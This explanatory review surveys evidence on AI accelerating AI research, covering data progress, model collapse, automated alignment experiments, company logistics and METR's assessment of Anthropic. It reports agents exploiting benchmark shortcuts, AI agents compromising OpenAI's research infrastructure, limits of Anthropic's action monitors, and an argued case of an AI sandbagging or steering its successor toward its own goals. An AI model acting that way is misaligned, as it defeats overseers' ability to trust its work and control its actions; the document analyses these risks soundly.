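If Gundlach and colleagues are right, figures such as "algorithms improve threefold a year" partly measure the growth of compute. A developer that adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only built bigger models would have seen its advantage over the LSTM widen every year. They show that a single series of models can appear to gain 63% a year in efficiency when compared with the LSTM, and nothing when compared with an ordinary Transformer.

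Algorithmic progress that depends on growing training compute stops if the supply of chips is fixed. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is otherwise optimistic about the loop's prospects, but concedes that this "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". If algorithms would have improved only half as fast with constant training compute, the return to research is half as large as it seemed, and the loop is half as strong.

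However, developers could still achieve new scale-dependent gains with a fixed number of chips. Frontier developers already train at enormous scale, so they would benefit immediately from a new architecture that improves faster with scale. Finding one is harder, because it may look no better than the existing architecture in a small experiment, or even worse. The small experiments that could ease a compute shortage are therefore also the most likely to miss it. The study also covers only the initial training on text, and only up to 2023. It leaves out reinforcement learning (training models with rewards for good work), which has since become a major source of progress.

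### Data

"Algorithmic progress" often means whatever improvement extra compute does not explain. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that a large part of this remainder comes from better training data. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge offered this argument as a judgement from experience and suggested testing it by training old and new architectures on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

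In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on the combinations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data was equivalent to a 12-fold increase in compute, and better recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two gains were mostly independent.

Tests on small models probably overstate the benefit of better data, because small models have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large models can absorb a lot of it without much harm. Much of the benefit of better training recipes, however, comes at large scale, partly because they keep huge training runs from breaking down. The results of Gundlach and colleagues are consistent with this, although Fogelson, a member of the group, has stressed that they do not claim that data accounts for the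 part of the 22,000 they could not explain. The group also measured how well models predict text, not how well they do on benchmarks.

If better data drove much of past progress, that progress used up a nonrenewable resource. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han compared are selections from one archive of the web, and better selection can improve data only up to a point. Developers have since turned to buying new material. Millidge puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply it, at around $1 billion each. Millidge also describes experts who write out their reasoning for models to copy, and programmers who build replicas of popular websites for models to practise on. An automated loop would have to take over this work too. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks much of the past improvement in data is the kind that automated researchers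 could make by trial and error, training on different data and keeping whatever works best.

Forethought sees two more difficult problems further along. First, human experts can't demonstrate anything better than their own best work, so beyond that level AI would have to construct better data itself, using scarce compute. Second, current models learn poorly from a handful of papers. They know the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that people have written about it, but a technique that AI invented last week would have none of these. AI might therefore match people at today's research, advance the field, and then fall behind them again on the techniques it had just created.

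Forethought thinks this would slow the loop but not stop it from accelerating, because every step would take longer by about the same proportion. If three successive steps would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, making each 50% longer gives 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so the steps still get shorter. But this assumes the proportional delay stays constant. If each step above the human level needs data that is harder to construct than the last, the steps may stop shrinking, and nobody has measurements from above that level. Forethought is less confident about the earlier stage of automating AI research, which may take many examples of good research judgement. These are much scarcer than examples of code.

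### A signal from outside

A model cannot overcome a shortage of training data just by writing its own. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) explains why. A successor that learns only to reproduce its predecessor's output becomes a copy if it learns perfectly, and otherwise drifts, for instance because a finite sample leaves out rare events. Nothing steers this drift toward improvement, and over many generations it can lead to *model collapse*, a progressive loss of accuracy and variety.

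Zenil and colleagues reject as too strong the idea that preventing this requires some fixed minimum of outside data in every generation. Their reason comes from a simple model in which each generation learns from a mixture of real data, with share α, and the previous model's output. Each generation then removes a fraction α of the remaining error. If α is always 0.1, about 12% of the original error is left after 20 generations. The error still shrinks towards zero if the share falls slowly, as in 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the share falls faster, as in 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error remains permanently.

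The signal need not come from people, either. A measurement, a proof checker or a program that crashes can all show that a model is wrong. AI research has many such signals, such as whether a new training method lowers the error on unseen text. The argument therefore rules out a loop in which a model learns only from its own writing, which few people who expect rapid self-improvement have in mind. According to the paper's subtitle, self-improvement is not near without "symbolic model synthesis", a term Zenil and colleagues define broadly enough to include any neural network that builds and tests explicit programs or equations. They say that frontier developers already use such methods. Their argument is stronger when the same model proposes ideas and judges them, because a rising score may then mean only that its proposals and judgments have become more consistent with each other. AI has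 made ideas very easy to generate, so they expect the bottleneck to move to deciding which ones are good.

### Low-hanging apples

Even with a perfect test for every idea, AI might run out of improvements that it is able to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an algorithm that needs improving to an apple tree. People pick slowly but can reach every apple. An AI agent picks quickly but only up to a certain height. If a share λ of the apples is within its reach, then

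apples left = λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

where x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending finds apples. Spending on agents has no effect on the last term, which stands for the apples at the top.

Suppose agents can reach only the low apples, which are half of those on the tree, but find them ten times as fast as people for the same money. The company should spend everything on agents until they have picked eight-ninths of the low apples, or 44% of all the apples. After that, it should spend the rest on people. A second agent would add little, because it would look for the same apples as the first.

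In most models of the loop, AI either makes human researchers more productive or adds to the number of researchers, so better AI permanently raises the rate of progress. Cunningham and Shetty instead predict that progress will speed up after each new model, then return to the human rate. These bursts may be hard to see because new models come out often and each human discovery puts further discoveries within reach of AI agents.

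Their evidence comes mostly from early 2026. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent spend about two days improving the training of a small language model. About 20 of the roughly 700 changes it tried helped, and together they cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11%. Karpathy had not found these changes by hand, but many were adjustments to settings, and he did not consider them ground-breaking. In a public contest to reach GPT-2's level as fast as possible, entrants have cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes since May 2024. One human contribution, a training method called Muon, saved 21%, and developers have since used it in very large models. Two of the recent contributions that involved AI saved about 1.2% and 0.9%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages the agents, because people had already made dozens of improvements before agents were used. Agents have done better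 elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve sped up an important piece of the Gemini training code by 23%.

Cunningham and Shetty value an agent's contribution to a well-studied problem at about a week of skilled human work in one passage and about a month in another, so their estimate is loose. It also describes agents as of March 2026, and their model implies that later agents will get further. Shallow gains from one generation are therefore weak evidence of what the next will achieve.

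Whether the loop can sustain itself then depends on how the apples are distributed on the tree. In the recursive version of the model, the agent's reach grows with every apple it picks. If each apple adds a centimetre, the agent keeps rising as long as it finds more than one new apple per centimetre. It could rise quickly where apples are dense, stall where they are sparse, and start again once people had picked enough apples above it. No one knows how the apples are distributed, and Cunningham and Shetty call this version only a proof of concept. They guess that the initial training of an AI model has many high apples, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive, and that prompts and the software around a model have more low ones.

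### Research with a score, and research without one

Agents have done best on tasks where a score measures their progress. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's answers. This problem stands in for that of supervising AI that is smarter than people. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

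The result, which Anthropic published in April 2026, is impressive but did not generalize well. Of two methods that the researchers tried on other subjects, one worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. When they applied one of the agents' best ideas to a production model, the model gained half a point, which is within the noise, though they suspect that they set it up badly. The agents also found shortcuts. On the mathematics task, the most common answer to a question was often correct, which let them score well without solving the research problem.

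A larger experiment followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten faults in small open models, such as deception and flattery. They guarded against shortcuts more carefully by requiring the agents to improve on several benchmarks at once without making the model less capable, and by keeping a further benchmark secret. For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven of the faults the people covered, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the people closed 20%. The agents' methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

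As Chen and colleagues say, the comparison was uneven. The people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were bound to do well by chance. But agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so human guidance on where to start seems to add little on problems of this kind. People still had to choose the problem and build a good set of benchmarks. The set mattered because agents that worked on only one benchmark found methods that did not generalise.

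Models do much worse when they have to judge research in advance. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, showed models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time.

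With so few pairs, chance can move a score by five points or more, so the 60% is rough. A commenter on *TASTE* also objected that both sides had made very little effort, because the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, and the model wrote only a short analysis and could not search the web. A more serious problem is that the test measures agreement with researchers, not whether the research would have succeeded, and a model with better judgement than the researchers would also disagree with them.

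In a larger test with similar results, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to assess the methods in 1,099 real machine-learning proposals, and used reviewers' opinions as a guide to which were sound. The models approved weak proposals 74% of the time. Telling them to be stricter mostly made them reject good proposals instead. The results look better for AI in Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, which favoured the model in 64% of cases. The tests measure different things, though, and a model might well make good decisions within a project but choose poorly which project to start.

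Research could still be very fast if people had to keep a small share of the tasks, such as those that need judgement, provided that those tasks are separate from the rest. Tadepalli derives a ceiling for a project that has unlimited compute. If AI can do a share α of the research tasks, the project can do at most 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − s)) times as much research as its people could do alone. Here s, between 0 and 1, measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. If s is 0 and AI can do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling is a tenfold speed-up, since all the people can move to the remaining tenth. If s is 0.5, the ceiling is a hundredfold with 90% of the tasks automated and fourfold with half of them automated. Judgement may not be separate from the other tasks, however, because one bad choice of direction wastes all the automated work that follows from it.

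The lack of a score is a particular problem for safety. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) considers a programme in which AI agents do the research needed to decide whether the next generation of agents is safe. Much of that work is hard to check, and the paper argues that the agents' mistakes could convince people that a dangerously misaligned system was safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone. A developer can measure a new model's capability far more easily than its safety, so automation may speed up capability work well before it can be trusted to assess safety.

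## What must a company organise before AI can do its research?

However capable a model is, it does no research until a company connects it to the work. The company has to arrange at least six things:

1. access for AI agents to its code and computing clusters
2. compute, both to run the agents and to run their experiments
3. permission for agents to choose experiments as well as carry them out
4. enough people or tools to check the results
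5. use of new models inside the company before their release
6. a way for results to reach the next training run

A company can also withdraw what AI needs to do research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a case from 20 July 2026. After discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that provides containers for training (isolated environments in which a model can run code) and later restored it with much tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply, and the models could do less even though they were no less capable.

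### Access to code and clusters

From 2023 to 2025, Anthropic's engineers mostly used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they pasted into their editors. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged before it launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. By May 2026, Claude's share was above 80%. Lines merged per engineer had been flat for four years. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer.

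The models were improving at the same time, so access explains only part of the progress. But even a much better model could not have done this work from a chat window. When tens of thousands of Anthropic's training jobs were crashing, Claude found the cause by testing one setting after another on the running jobs. It could do that because an engineer had given it access to the cluster.

An agent that can repair training jobs can also break them, as OpenAI's experience in July suggests. A company that wants the loop to run quickly must therefore accept some security risk or work to contain it.

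### Compute for the agents

Coding agents use chips that could otherwise run experiments, train models or serve paying customers. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day on coding agents, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000, comparable to a salary. One in ten used more than $7,000 a day. The chips cost OpenAI less than these prices suggest, but it could have sold the same capacity to customers.

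Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. This measures only running time, and an agent can run all day without making progress. Still, the spending is deliberate, and it has grown very quickly. Emberson's title gives the recent pace: *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November the heaviest users were spending up to $23,000 a day.

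The share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. This shows that OpenAI changed its priorities, but not that agents now use most of its research chips. A share can't exceed 100%, so this one must have started below 1%. If it started at 0.1%, it reached 10%, and if it started at 0.01%, it reached only 1%.

Experiments were the main use of compute before agents became common. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute that year, roughly $5 billion of it on research and development and $2 billion on running models for users. A company can get chips for agents by running fewer experiments, serving fewer customers or buying more hardware. If it takes them from experiments, it may worsen the shortage of compute for experiments just as its agents produce more ideas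 to test.

Better hardware and software relieve some of this pressure. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

Managers can also move chips quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI confined its new Astra model to more secure research environments after early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the drop. Total compute for this kind of training therefore fell only slightly, although the other models may have been less useful for research.

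### Tasks and decisions

AI's ability mainly determines which tasks it can automate, but the company must also permit it to make decisions. A company might keep choosing its own experiments even if agents would choose better ones. It might also let agents choose even if they do it rather badly, as long as their mistakes only waste some compute.

Most published figures are about tasks. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work. The company plans to publish such measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. "Leads" is the level just below AL5, where Claude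 does most of the task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise.

Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% by August. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Anthropic found no work at AL5. A company could reach the "leads" level on every task and still have people choose all the tasks.

To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories of varying detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The 26% therefore relies on one Claude model to grade the work of others, and on written records that may omit a choice two researchers made over lunch.

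OpenAI's milestones make the distinction between tasks and decisions more explicit. In September 2026, the company reported that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. The intern may already have much of the experimental skill that the automated researcher will need. The larger change is that the automated researcher would choose the questions, though OpenAI still intends it to work under human supervision.

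OpenAI has also sorted its agents' output by phase of research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more in every phase in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the text they produced. That fraction would be small even if agents made many of the important choices, because an agent might write ten thousand lines of code to carry out a choice that takes one sentence to state. We learn more from OpenAI's direct statement that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

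People also step in during tasks. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of their successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By November, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, according to Udinmwen. They completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. A sensible company will therefore delegate some parts of research long before others.

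Anthropic's tests give mixed evidence on how much a company would gain by delegating the decisions too. A model's choices beat those of Anthropic's researchers 64% of the time, but all 129 moments in that comparison were ones at which the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. The choices were judged by a separate Claude model that could see how the session had turned out. In a footnote, Anthropic reports the same test on 127 moments at which the researcher had made a strong choice, and there the models did better only about 20% of the time.

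Together, the two results give a rough idea of when it would be better to let the model decide. If a share p of all decisions are bad, the model makes the better choice in 0.64p + 0.20(1 − p) of cases, which exceeds one half only if p is above 68%. Unless Anthropic's researchers are wrong about two-thirds of the time, they should not yet hand over every decision. They would gain more from asking the model for a second opinion when a project is going badly, provided they can tell that it is. This calculation is based on how often the model's choice is better, not how much better, so it could understate the benefit of a few very valuable corrections.

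### Checking what the agents produce

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and human review became a bottleneck. The company now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic ran this reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

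That is useful, but people wrote the code in the test, so it does not show how well Claude finds mistakes in its own code, where it may have the same blind spots as a reviewer that it had as the author. Claude's review also missed two-thirds of those bugs. If a company responds to a shortage of reviewers by reviewing less carefully, it can keep the loop running for a while, but it will be building later work on errors.

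Anthropic also monitors what its agents do, again mostly with AI. One system examines actions before an agent carries them out. In August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, IT之家 reports. Another system reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week for further checks. People see roughly the 50 most serious, or about one in 2,000 of those flagged. A company can supervise a very large number of agents this way without a large staff, but only if it trusts the monitors. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses much of what they do wrong.

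These systems look for dangerous actions, so they may not detect an experiment that an agent carried out safely but interpreted wrongly. Somebody who understands the research has to catch that kind of error, and Anthropic's staff already have more than they can attend to. The company says its new ideas and tools have multiplied far beyond what it can pursue.

### Using models before release

A company that used only released models for its research would lose time in every round of the loop, because testing and preparing a model for customers can take months. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4. Anthropic uses its models internally before releasing them. Its chart of code output marks separate dates for internal access to Claude Mythos Preview and for its release, and in March 2026 the company was already asking 130 research staff how much the model increased their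 output.

A company can run the feedback loop without releasing its models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including seven from frontier companies, four who had left such companies, and nine academics. They asked whether companies would release models that could significantly accelerate AI research or keep them for themselves. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep the models internal, 20% expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or on government.

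The paper's abstract gives a higher number, reporting that 17 of the 25 researchers expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be *increasingly* reserved for companies or governments. That claim is broader because it includes government use and a gradual shift toward secrecy, so the lower count is the better guide to what the researchers thought companies would do with a model that could speed up research.

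Twelve interviewees cited competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models internal. Ten cited limited compute, since a chip that serves a customer can't also do research. One former employee of a frontier company suggested that $100,000 of compute might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. Six raised security or the danger that rivals would copy the model's abilities. Interviewees also saw pressures against keeping the models internal. Ten pointed to the need for revenue and investment. A startup founder thought that researchers preoccupied with superintelligence forget that their employers have to raise another $20 billion every year. Seven interviewees expected governments to intervene, and one of them expected an FBI raid.

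Some answers fit neither category. A company might train a very capable model, keep it for itself, and sell smaller models trained to imitate it. One doctoral student expected this because the large model would be expensive to serve and rivals could learn from its outputs. Anthropic's early internal access to Mythos Preview is a milder arrangement, in which staff get access first and customers get it later.

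The interviews are better evidence of which reasons people in the field find persuasive than of how common each view is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, recruited ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and used Claude to sort the transcripts into positions. The interviews also took place before agents did most of the coding at Anthropic. But participants already saw what internal use would mean for outsiders, and those who thought internal use more likely tended to worry more about oversight.

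### Reaching the next training run

A discovery closes the loop only when the company uses it to build or run a later model. According to OpenAI, researchers first have to design an improvement, write evaluations to measure it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and integrate the ideas that work into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

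Agents often complete only part of the research process. One of the best ideas from Wen and colleagues' agents barely helped a production model, and to find that out, someone at the company had to test it on chips that had other uses. An organisation that is good at generating results but slow to test them at full scale would automate a lot of research but have only a weak feedback loop.

Companies can leave this last decision to people without slowing research much, because they start major training runs far less often than they merge code or launch experiments. But human approval might mean little if agents designed the changes, ran the tests and summarised the evidence, because the people approving the run might have no independent way to judge it.

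### Does the AI have to want a better successor?

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI capable of building a more powerful one would face the same danger that people face. The new system might not share its goals, and might be strong enough to replace or defeat it. An AI that understood this would have reason not to build the new system unless it knew how to align that system with its own goals.

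This argument improves on the old picture of a machine that seeks more intelligence because intelligence helps with almost any goal. But it assumes a lot. The AI must care about goals beyond its current task, recognise that a successor could threaten them, and not yet be able to align that successor. An AI would have no reason to stop if it learned to improve models before it understood the danger, or if it regarded its successor's success as its own.

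The argument is even weaker when a company directs the work. Anthropic's agents fix crashes, speed up code and run experiments, and none of these tasks requires an AI to want a successor. OpenAI's intern works on tasks that people define. The company wants the better model, pays for it and combines the results, much as a firm can automate a factory with the help of workers who don't want it automated. Unlike those workers, the models can't leave for another employer, and the company can retrain or replace one that refuses.

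An AI that objected to its successor might refuse openly, which the company would notice, or deliberately do poor work, which the company might miss. An AI that had solved the alignment problem Salib describes could be worse for the company, since it might cooperate eagerly while shaping the successor to serve its own goals. Anthropic also considers the danger that, without any such plan, the occasional misalignment of today's models could become more frequent and harder to understand as they build their successors.

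## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic, but the size of the effect is uncertain and much of the evidence is secret. The best public source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR runs on donations and takes no payment from the companies it works with, though they give it free use of their models.

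### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in about as much time as two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw how unreleased models scored but, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems.

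METR measured the pace of progress using Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR varied its method of analysis, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. This range is the better guide to the uncertainty because the confidence interval doesn't account for the choice of method.

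The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the second is right, the 1.4 is less reliable.

Unreleased models make it hard to argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. One could make that case from the public models alone. Including the latest internal models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a system card (the document a developer publishes about a new model).

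Most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic had been more cautious in a public document in August, saying that AI had sped up its research considerably but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of that document, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

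### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

Anthropic's computing power was already growing before October 2025 and contributing to the earlier pace of progress, so more compute could explain the acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for training compute, including how much went to each kind of training, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, though it thinks other factors probably played a part when progress first sped up in late 2025. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combine the two judgements in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* and conclude that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast.

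Training compute is not the only kind, however. If AI makes researchers twice as productive, a sensible company will also want about twice as many chips for testing their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that METR did not rule out this kind of growth. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

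Doubling both labour and research compute doubles progress, but labour contributes only 55% of the increase, measured in logarithms. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportion attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to the extra research compute.

Tadepalli assumes that Anthropic can keep getting research compute at the same price, but concedes that this is probably false. The company has to buy more chips or take them away from training and customers. If compute gets more expensive as the company uses more, it will add less, and AI deserves more of the credit. But to bring AI's share back to 80%, the price would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling of compute use. In METR's interviews, at least one researcher said they were held back by ideas and compute and no longer by code, which fits Tadepalli's account.

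Whether to credit AI or the chips is partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have had less reason to add the chips if AI had not given its researchers more to test. The distinction still matters for the feedback loop, since the part of the acceleration that depends on extra research compute would disappear if the supply of chips stopped growing.

Progress might also have sped up because developers changed how they train models. *METR Time Horizons* finds that a different measure, the length of tasks models can complete, has been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It attributes the change to the rapid expansion of reinforcement learning and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of compute. This is a reasonable explanation for the earlier acceleration, but a less convincing one for the acceleration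 METR measured at Anthropic. Developers were already expanding reinforcement learning between March 2024 and October 2025, so METR's baseline includes much of the effect.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

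The growth of the index is public, but the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure on trust. Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. That may be so, but METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it.

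METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

### Well-specified tasks and the rest

Benchmarks consist mostly of tasks with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. Developers can train models on similar tasks by rewarding correct answers, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do work that nobody knows how to score. We have already seen this gap in research, where agents outdid people at improving a benchmark score but models were poor judges of which proposals were worth pursuing. Anthropic's benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models get nearly everything right, so fewer questions distinguish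 one strong model from another. METR is unsure how well its figures reflect broader real-world ability.

METR also found that AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers reported "signs of life". If the pace has doubled, people were still making the most important contributions.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AI research mostly requires work on well-specified tasks. Patel (2026) argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient. There is little evidence that AI can ask deep questions in mathematics, yet it has solved a Millennium Prize problem. The same persistence, applied to combinations of known ideas, might advance AI research considerably.

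Patel's argument is a good reply to anyone who thines AI must first learn to invent whole new fields. But the comparison with mathematics overlooks how much computation a test can take. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, whereas a new training method may need a large experiment to show whether it works. The argument is therefore strongest for improvements that developers can test on a small scale.

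### Surveys, code and a trial from 2025

Before METR's assessment, most of the evidence came from asking people how much AI helped them. METR had already found a reason to distrust their answers. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers could use AI for some tasks but not for others. METR (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, although they believed it was making them about 20% faster. When METR gave some of the same tasks to an AI agent, the agent's code often passed all the automated tests but very rarely passed human review.

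The trial's measurement of programmers' speed is now out of date. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, says that METR could not run another trial of this kind because programmers now prefer working with AI so strongly. The trial is still evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

Later self-reports are much higher. A wide range of engineers and researchers surveyed by METR reported a gain of around twofold. The median gain reported by Anthropic's research staff in March 2026 was fourfold. By November, informal reports from Anthropic's staff had reached about twelvefold, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

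There are reasons besides misperception to think that such numbers are too high. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, its coarse answer options and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. Kwa gives the example of redoing a project's entire statistical method for one sanity check. If AI does a week's manual work in an hour, but the result is worth only an hour of anyone's time, the researcher has not gained a week. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* favors asking a few employees who have thought carefully about what "uplift" means over surveying an unbiased sample.

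Code output is easier to count, but coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa starts from the eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI does not speed up the other half. In the simplest model, their output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

Kwa's answer stays between about 2.75 and 2.9 across a wide range of assumptions about how far extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is of little use without more thinking, researchers will spend less of their time coding, so they must be coding extremely fast to produce eight times as much code. That frees a lot of time for thinking. If code can replace much of the other work, they will spend more time coding, and a smaller speed-up in coding explains the same output.

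The estimate falls if AI leads programmers to write more code for the same task. In the 2025 trial, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Assuming a middle value of 1.8, Anthropic's real output rose only 4.4-fold. If AI also helps less with the most important code, the researchers' gain is about twofold. Kwa estimates roughly 2.5-fold, and says that others at METR disagree.

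Even this is a speed-up of the researchers, not of the research, which also needs experiments. Greenblatt's formula converts one into the other:

| Evidence | Speed-up of researchers | Speed-up of software progress with no extra research compute |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey of engineers and researchers | about 2 | 1.5 |
| Kwa's estimate from Anthropic's code | about 2.5 | 1.7 |
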